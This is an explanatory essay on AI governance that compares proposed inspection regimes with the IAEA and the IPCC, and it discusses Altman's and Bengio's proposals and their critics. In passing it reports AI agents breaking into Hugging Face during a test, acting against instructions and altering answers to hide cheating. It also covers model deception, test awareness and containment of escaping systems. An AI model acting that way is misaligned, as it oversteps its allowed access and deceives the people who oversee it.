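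The IAEA began work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get help with civilian nuclear technology in return. They declare their nuclear sites and the amount of fissile material at each. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and it is scarce because making it takes large, expensive plants.

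Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. They add the material that has arrived at a site to the opening stock, subtract what has left, and measure what is there to see if it matches. If a plant started the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and shipped 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors need an explanation for a gap of that size.

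Accounting has limits even for plutonium. A large reprocessing plant can extract 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel, so a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and visits at short notice. A greater weakness is that accounts cover only the sites a country declares. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites before the 1991 Gulf War, but discovered its large secret weapons programme only after the war. The agency has since gained wider powers to visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples in countries that agree to this.

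The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, whose permanent members can block action. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A Quartz article on OpenAI's proposal considered this mixed record little reassurance for an AI agency. But only nine countries have the bomb today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have it by the 1970s. American security guarantees to allies are part of the reason, and inspection made it easier for rivals to trust one another's promises.

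### Counting chips instead of uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept this part of the analogy in *AI and the A-bomb*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, so an agency could record them as they leave the factory. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. OpenAI's founders also suggested tracking computing power and energy.

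An AI agency would also face the 1% problem. If it registered 10 million chips and lost track of 1% of them, the missing 100,000 could fill a large data centre. Inspectors could also look for that data centre by the power and cooling it would need.

A more basic difficulty is that models can be copied. Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium because some of the stock is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original intact. Soviet spies copied the design of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make the plutonium, which took years. A stolen model is ready to use, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Klyman and Piliero add that once a developer publishes a model openly, little can stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. An agency could still require companies to guard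 their unpublished models, but its inspectors would be checking the companies' security rather than looking for missing material.

Better algorithms also make chip counts a less reliable basis for regulation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 80,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years and 1,250 in four. The physics of nuclear bombs allows no comparable reduction in the material needed to build one. An agency that regulated by chip count would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would eventually be inspecting universities and ordinary businesses.

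Klyman and Piliero also argue that AI lacks the sharp line between peaceful and military work that they see in nuclear technology. That line is less sharp than they suggest, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, which is why Iran's programme caused so much alarm. But inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. Most reactor fuel contains less than 5% uranium-235, while the uranium in bombs usually contains about 90%. No such measurement separates an AI model that helps chemists design medicines from one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent, because the same model may do both.

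One way around both problems is to measure what a model can do. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after proving that their safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, and a lower figure means better prediction.

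Unlike a chip count, perplexity would reflect improvements in algorithms. But it does not show what a model would try to do, and a company could improve a model's skill at a particular task without changing the score much. Someone would also have to make sure that companies reported their scores honestly. Altman and Brockman did not say who would do that, where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it, although the IAEA comparison had been meant to answer those questions.

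Researchers have proposed more detailed ways to check compliance. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, while the developer keeps a record of the data and settings. An inspector would pick some chips, repeat a short stretch of the recorded training and see whether it produced the saved snapshots. If it did not, the chips had been doing something other than the recorded training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features inside chips to programmes for whistleblowers. It concluded that countries could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the tools did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested.

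Even with good tools, no international agency could inspect OpenAI without the US government's consent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, and it let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it. Altman wants inspectors inside the most advanced AI companies, which is more like sending them into the American and Russian weapons laboratories. A better precedent is the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases. Both governments wanted that treaty, but in September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

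Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what countries do with AI than who has it. One of their models is a 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet warships avoided dangerous manoeuvres near each other. They suggest that governments could warn one another of AI accidents and large training runs, and share safety technology, as the United States did with locks for nuclear weapons. Such agreements are better suited to preventing misuse, such as propaganda abroad, than loss of control, because a government can't promise how a system it no longer controls will behave.

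Others want something stronger than inspection. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a single international project with a monopoly on building AGI, modelled largely on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly ran communications satellites. A monopoly would end the race between companies, but whoever ran it would have enormous power, so the proposal is also designed to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic activity, and the Soviet Union refused. The IAEA, founded 11 years later, had much weaker powers.

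### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

For three years the IAEA idea remained mostly a proposal. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman described this as the company's biggest single wake-up call. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive who stayed at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade, according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could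 kill us by decade-end'* (2026).

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed him. Musk also supported a slowdown. According to Martindale (2026) in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were among those who wanted outside oversight. Trump, the Chinese authorities and Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed the safety fears.

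Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, and he hoped other companies would do the same. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026) notes that antitrust law could be an obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. This is a practical argument for a public inspectorate, since companies that slow down because a law requires it are not forming a cartel.

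On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, that would forbid every powerful model, since nobody can prove that a risk is zero. His working rule was looser. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that he wanted companies to train a model only if they could make a strong case that people would keep control of it. He also wanted common standards so that countries could verify compliance. He largely agreed with Bengio, who spoke before him and favours international treaties.

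Less than two weeks later, Altman told Politico that the world should accept some harm from AI because of its benefits. The two positions are compatible if he meant ordinary harm, such as fraud or lost jobs, rather than catastrophe. But a company cannot always tell in advance which kind of harm a new model will cause, so it matters a great deal who judges the safety case.

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* revealed that Altman told OpenAI's staff in October about three possible futures. In one, a body like the IAEA enforces safety standards. In another, the leading laboratories merge or pool their work, as European countries do in physics at CERN. In the third, one company develops AI that can improve itself and uses its advantage to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on. Altman called that outcome "terrible" and leaned towards the IAEA model,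 according to Long Yue (2026) of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He also said that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime.

Long reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a joint Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would support independent assessors inside each company. The plan resembles the voluntary first step in OpenAI's 2023 post. Unlike the IAEA, the authority would be set up by the organisations it checks. The companies still disagree about whether it should run its own tests or leave them to others.

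Altman's view of inevitability has also changed. In 2023 he and his co-founders wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might fail. In November 2026 he and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that, on a podcast released on 6 December, Altman doubted that companies could let AI improve itself without limits and have nothing go wrong. If an agreement could prevent unlimited self-improvement, then technology does not happen simply because it is possible.

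### The charge of self-interest

Many critics distrust these comparisons because of who makes them. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and of paradise both exaggerate what AI can do. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which helps to sell it. Like Luccioni, they think talk of extinction distracts from present harm. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, also questioned the companies' motives in September 2026. According to Long, Mark Zuckerberg and Huang object instead that heavy regulation would burden new developers and lead to "regulatory capture", in which rules end up serving the established companies.

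Altman's record partly supports the critics. In 2023, while he was asking for a global inspectorate for future systems, OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of a law that would apply to its existing products. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, although he had proposed licences two years earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace in September 2026.

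Other evidence counts against a purely commercial motive. Altman published his 2015 warning before he had an AI company to promote. OpenAI says that it paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 even though this hurt its competitive position, and it later shelved a model that had failed its safety tests. Coxon gave up his job to deliver his warning, as did David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned in October. Robinson criticized the company, arguing that AI laboratories should run like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error".

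Academics who do not run AI companies give the same warning. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the signatories of the 2023 statement included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. Their signatures are hard to explain as advertising for OpenAI. But their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests, because many of them rely on the same theoretical arguments and could all be wrong together. Bender and Marcus, who also have no AI company to protect, reach the opposite conclusion.

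Motives matter more when companies propose specific rules. If audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a start-up with $40 million. OpenAI's threshold would exempt the start-up at first, but not once it built a model good enough to compete. A government could answer the accusation that it was protecting incumbents by paying for the inspections itself and not letting companies choose their inspectors.

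## Yoshua Bengio's comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change

Yoshua Bengio has compared AI with both nuclear weapons and climate change, mostly to explain how governments should handle AI. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. He has spent most of his career in academic research, some of it on climate. In 2019 he co-wrote *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, which surveys uses such as forecasting electricity demand. Researchers at Mila also built a website that showed people what their own street would look like flooded.

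Bengio used to think AI smarter than people was 20 to 100 years away. After ChatGPT appeared, he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. By then he had also concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system safe. "One plus one equals two," he said of these two beliefs in a late 2023 interview, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build trustworthy AI. The governments of Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

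### Nuclear weapons as a shared danger

In March 2023, Bengio said that AI could be "as destructive as nuclear bombs", the closest he came to comparing the size of the two dangers. Patriquin (2023), in *AI potentially ‘as destructive as nuclear bombs,’ Mila founder says*, reported the remark from the launch of a study of AI governance. In that remark, Bengio put AI's potential for harm level with the bomb's but did not say which danger is greater or more likely.

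Three months later, in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that a technology's danger depends on its power, how independently it acts and how many people can use it. Nuclear weapons are extremely powerful, but few people can obtain the material or operate them. AI is easier to access because anyone can download software, and chatbot users do not even need to know how to program. He therefore wanted committees, rather than individuals, to decide how to test the first superhuman systems, as with nuclear bombs.

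In the same document, Bengio cited the first atomic test, in July 1945, as an example of people taking an extreme risk. The test went ahead although some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the physicists had calculated beforehand that this almost certainly would not happen. AI developers are in a worse position in this respect, because they have no established theory from which to make a similar calculation.

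University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024) takes its title from a remark by Bengio and likens him to the nuclear pioneers who later campaigned to protect humanity from their own work. An AI disaster might not persuade governments to act. After Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union built more than 60,000 warheads, and 23 years passed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told US senators that they must not wait for a crisis, and he asked for a treaty and a United Nations agency similar to the IAEA.

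In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Bengio whether AI was a weapon of mass destruction. He replied, "Not now, but it could become" (Sharma, 2026, *Godfather of AI Yoshua Bengio warns that AI 'could become' a weapon*). As an example of misuse, he said that an AI that designs medicines could also design pathogens.

That June, Bloomberg asked him whether countries with advanced AI would deter one another, as nuclear powers do. He saw some similarity, but pointed to the "massive financial incentives" that push AI companies to go faster, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *We’re Building Systems That We Don’t Know How to Control* (2026). Deterrence also depends on governments controlling their weapons and fearing retaliation, so it could not restrain an AI that nobody controls.

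Bengio's comparison works better for agreements between rivals. In an interview in Geneva in July, he argued that the United States and China both have an interest in keeping third parties from turning AI into a weapon, and compared this to their interest in nuclear agreements (GZERO Media's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026)). The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent. American and Soviet diplomats drafted much of it together during the Cold War because each side feared the spread of nuclear weapons more than it disliked dealing with the other.

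In September Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026)). In Digi.no's *KI er som kjernefysiske våpen* ("AI is like nuclear weapons") (2026), he said that controlling AI is an international challenge, as it is with nuclear weapons, which is a narrower claim than the headline. The comparison does not establish how dangerous AI is relative to nuclear weapons, since countries also have treaties on whaling and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

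### Climate policy as a model

Critics such as Whittaker and Luccioni regard talk of extinction as a distraction from present harm. Bengio has answered this objection with a comparison to climate policy, which includes both mitigation (emitting less carbon to limit warming) and adaptation (preparing for the warming that happens anyway, for example by building sea walls). Pillay (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio*, quotes him as saying that the near-term and long-term risks of AI are related in the same way, and that "of course, we need to do both".

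Bengio's comparison with climate change is imperfect. Droughts and rising seas have a common cause, so cutting emissions helps with both, but biased loan software and an AI that escapes control have less in common. Bengio considers both AI problems failures of alignment, meaning that the system doesn't do what people intend, and he expects the same audits and oversight to help with both. A regulator who can demand test results could ask about bias and hacking, but an audit of a bank's loan software would not stop an AI agent from copying itself onto other computers.

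When Pillay suggested that governments have limited attention, Bengio pointed to the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, both of which covered near-term and extreme risks. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European law still shows that legislators can deal with both kinds of risk at once.

Bengio has also borrowed an enforcement idea from climate policy. Some economists want countries that tax carbon to charge a levy on imports from countries that do not, so that nobody gains by polluting. In the Obsolete interview, he proposed that countries with common AI safety rules trade freely with one another and put up barriers against AI products from outside. This would give countries a reason to join even without an inspectorate that could punish them. However, these barriers would be harder to enforce than a levy on goods such as steel, because AI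 services cross borders over the internet and do not pass through customs.

Bengio's most developed climate comparison is with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Founded in 1988, the IPCC reviews published research rather than doing its own. Every five to seven years, hundreds of unpaid scientists summarise what that research supports. They give probability terms fixed meanings, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 works. Experts and governments comment on the drafts, and governments then approve the summary line by line. The process is slow, but governments cannot easily dismiss sentences they have approved.

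In 2023 Bengio called for "a kind of IPCC" for AI. That November, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a scientific report with him as chair. Maclean's predicted that it would be to AI what the IPCC's reports are to climate change. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The experts had full control over the content, so governments did not have to approve each line. They can publish every year, which suits a fast-moving field, but governments have not committed to the findings.

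The United Nations has since set up a second body, a 40-member panel that Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released its preliminary report in July 2026 (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

Neither AI body has evidence like the IPCC's. Scientists understand how carbon dioxide traps heat, and they have measured its concentration in the air continuously since 1958 and global temperatures since 1850. They can therefore estimate that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of how much danger another 100,000 chips would add. Bengio conceded in the Obsolete interview that he could not simulate human behaviour and future research the way scientists simulate the climate.

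The evidence has improved since then. At the launch of the 2026 report, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) lists early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, such as a model recognising that it is being tested. Experiments can show that AI systems do these things, but not how likely such behaviour is to lead to a catastrophe.

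### The precautionary argument

When the evidence is this limited, Bengio relies on the precautionary principle, which says to guard against serious or irreversible harm even before knowing how likely it is (Owen, in *AI's existential risks*). He thinks of regulation as insurance. In his FAQ, he divided the risk into four statements to help people judge it. All four assume no major change to regulation. He calls an AI "superhuman" if it outperforms people on a vast range of tasks.

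- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If A is true, someone on Earth will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- **C:** If A is true, someone on Earth will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
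- **D:** Even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe.

If PA is the probability of A, and so on, the risk of catastrophe is approximately:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose someone puts A at 0.8, B and C at 0.1 each, and D at 0.5. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance of at least one is 0.19. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.076, or 7.6%.

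The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the same person had more faith in society's defences and put D at 0.9, the risk would fall to 1.5%. With D at 0.1, it would rise to 13.7%. Someone who thought those two values equally likely should average the results, which gives 7.6% again, so being unsure is not a reason to treat the risk as zero.

The formula also treats B and C as independent, although the carelessness that allowed one would probably allow the other. If they always occurred together, the middle part would be 0.1 instead of 0.19, and the risk would be 4%. These results also aren't comparable with the forecasting tournament's figures, because Bengio counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as a catastrophe, even if few people die.

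Bengio cares so much about access because the chance that "someone on Earth" will misuse a superhuman AI grows with the number of organisations that have one. Suppose 1,000 organisations have such an AI, and each has a 0.1% chance of giving it a catastrophic instruction. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only one organisation has the AI, the chance is 0.1%. Bengio notes that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. He compares AI to nuclear weapons for the same reason, since governments have tightly limited who has the bomb.

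A technical solution would lower C but not necessarily B. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his latest research had raised his optimism "by a big margin", because it pointed to a way of building safe AI. But as he had said in 2023, someone could use the same methods unsafely.

### LeCun's objections

Bengio told the Senate in 2023 that LeCun shared his estimate that human-level AI could arrive within a few years to a couple of decades. Both men also thought AI still lacked important aspects of reasoning. LeCun has since been much more dismissive of the danger. In May 2024 he wrote that nobody had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared urgent efforts to control superhuman AI to worrying in 1925 about how to control jet airliners.

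Bengio had already answered a similar point about the Wright brothers. He wrote that AI was well past that stage, since more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT, and that governments are slow to adapt. He also argued that licensing, audits and reporting rules do not depend on the exact form a technology takes. AI's later success in mathematics has weakened the claim that it cannot reason, though LeCun was thinking partly of how well animals understand the physical world.

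Another weakness of the airliner comparison is that engineers made flying safe largely by learning from crashes. That method, like Hinton's hope for a warning, depends on people being able to recover from the early accidents.

LeCun also doubts that machines would want power, arguing that the urge to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence. Bengio replies, much as Bostrom did, that staying switched on would help an AI achieve almost any goal. He adds that some people would deliberately give an AI the goal of surviving.

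By 2024 Bengio thought that others were exaggerating the split. He told Owen that he and LeCun differed over timing and over whether companies could contain the risk, but that both accepted the risk was possible. The attack on Hugging Face has not settled their disagreement. LeCun attributes such incidents mainly to engineering failures, and the companies had indeed secured some of their test environments poorly. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio instead stressed the agents' behaviour, saying that they had acted against instructions and changed their answers to hide their cheating. Both descriptions can be accurate. Better security would help, but companies would have to keep improving it as their models became better hackers.

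### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that forecasts like these of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters have no past cases to count, as insurers do with car crashes. They also have no theory that lets them calculate the risk the way astronomers use physics to calculate an asteroid's path. They have to rely on personal judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions does not show that someone can judge very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor did not think a government should restrict people's freedom on the basis of such forecasts.

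Bengio's formula is open to this objection because it multiplies several personal judgements together. He replies that "uncertain" does not mean "unlikely". He wrote in the FAQ that when a scenario is plausible but its details are unclear, the right response is to investigate it rather than dismiss it. This is a good argument for research, but a government cannot use it to decide how much freedom or money to give up. If the possible loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance could seem to justify any restriction. Bengio partly avoids this problem by looking for measures that people would not regret if the danger proved small. Registering large models may be one such measure. Restricting who can use them is harder to defend this way, because the restriction has serious drawbacks even if the danger never appears.

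Narayanan and Kapoor discuss such restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people still in control. They argue that limiting its spread as if it were a weapon would be hard to enforce, because the cost of building a given model keeps falling. They also argue that it would concentrate power in a few companies or governments and leave everyone else unprepared if a model leaked. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences where attacks would occur. For example, companies can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, and DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

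In the formula, Narayanan and Kapoor want to raise D, while Bengio mainly wants to lower B and C. In the example above, halving both B and C would cut the risk from 7.6% to 3.9%, and raising D from 0.5 to 0.75 would cut it to 3.8%. The better policy therefore depends on which change is easier to make, which may vary with the threat. A company can often repair a software flaw within days, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year, so restricting access is more attractive for AI that could design a virus.

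Like advocates of resilience, Bengio wants AI systems that can defend against attacks. He would restrict access to AI only if it is superhuman and has not been shown to be safe. He accepts that controls could concentrate power, so he proposes putting the most powerful systems under international organisations with democratic oversight. Like Forethought's proposed monopoly, these organisations would need their own safeguards.

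### The October 2026 letter

On 13 October 2026 Bengio, Hinton and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries, though not LeCun, published an open letter about AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing these systems and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. They also wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) notes that six companies had recently signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement. The scientists considered voluntary promises insufficient.

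David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said its drafters had consulted both AI and security researchers (Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and the release of models. But the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

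In 2023, Bengio considered isolating an AI one useful measure among several, but he had doubts about it. He wrote that people still have to communicate with an isolated AI, and it could influence them. Companies also earn money by connecting their models to the world, and someone could steal a model from its isolated network.

The registry should appeal even to people who distrust his probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour closer monitoring of AI failures. The signatories want every containment failure reported and eventually made public. If companies comply, researchers could count how often AI systems escape and check whether the rate rises as models improve. They would still have to judge how likely an escape is to end in catastrophe.
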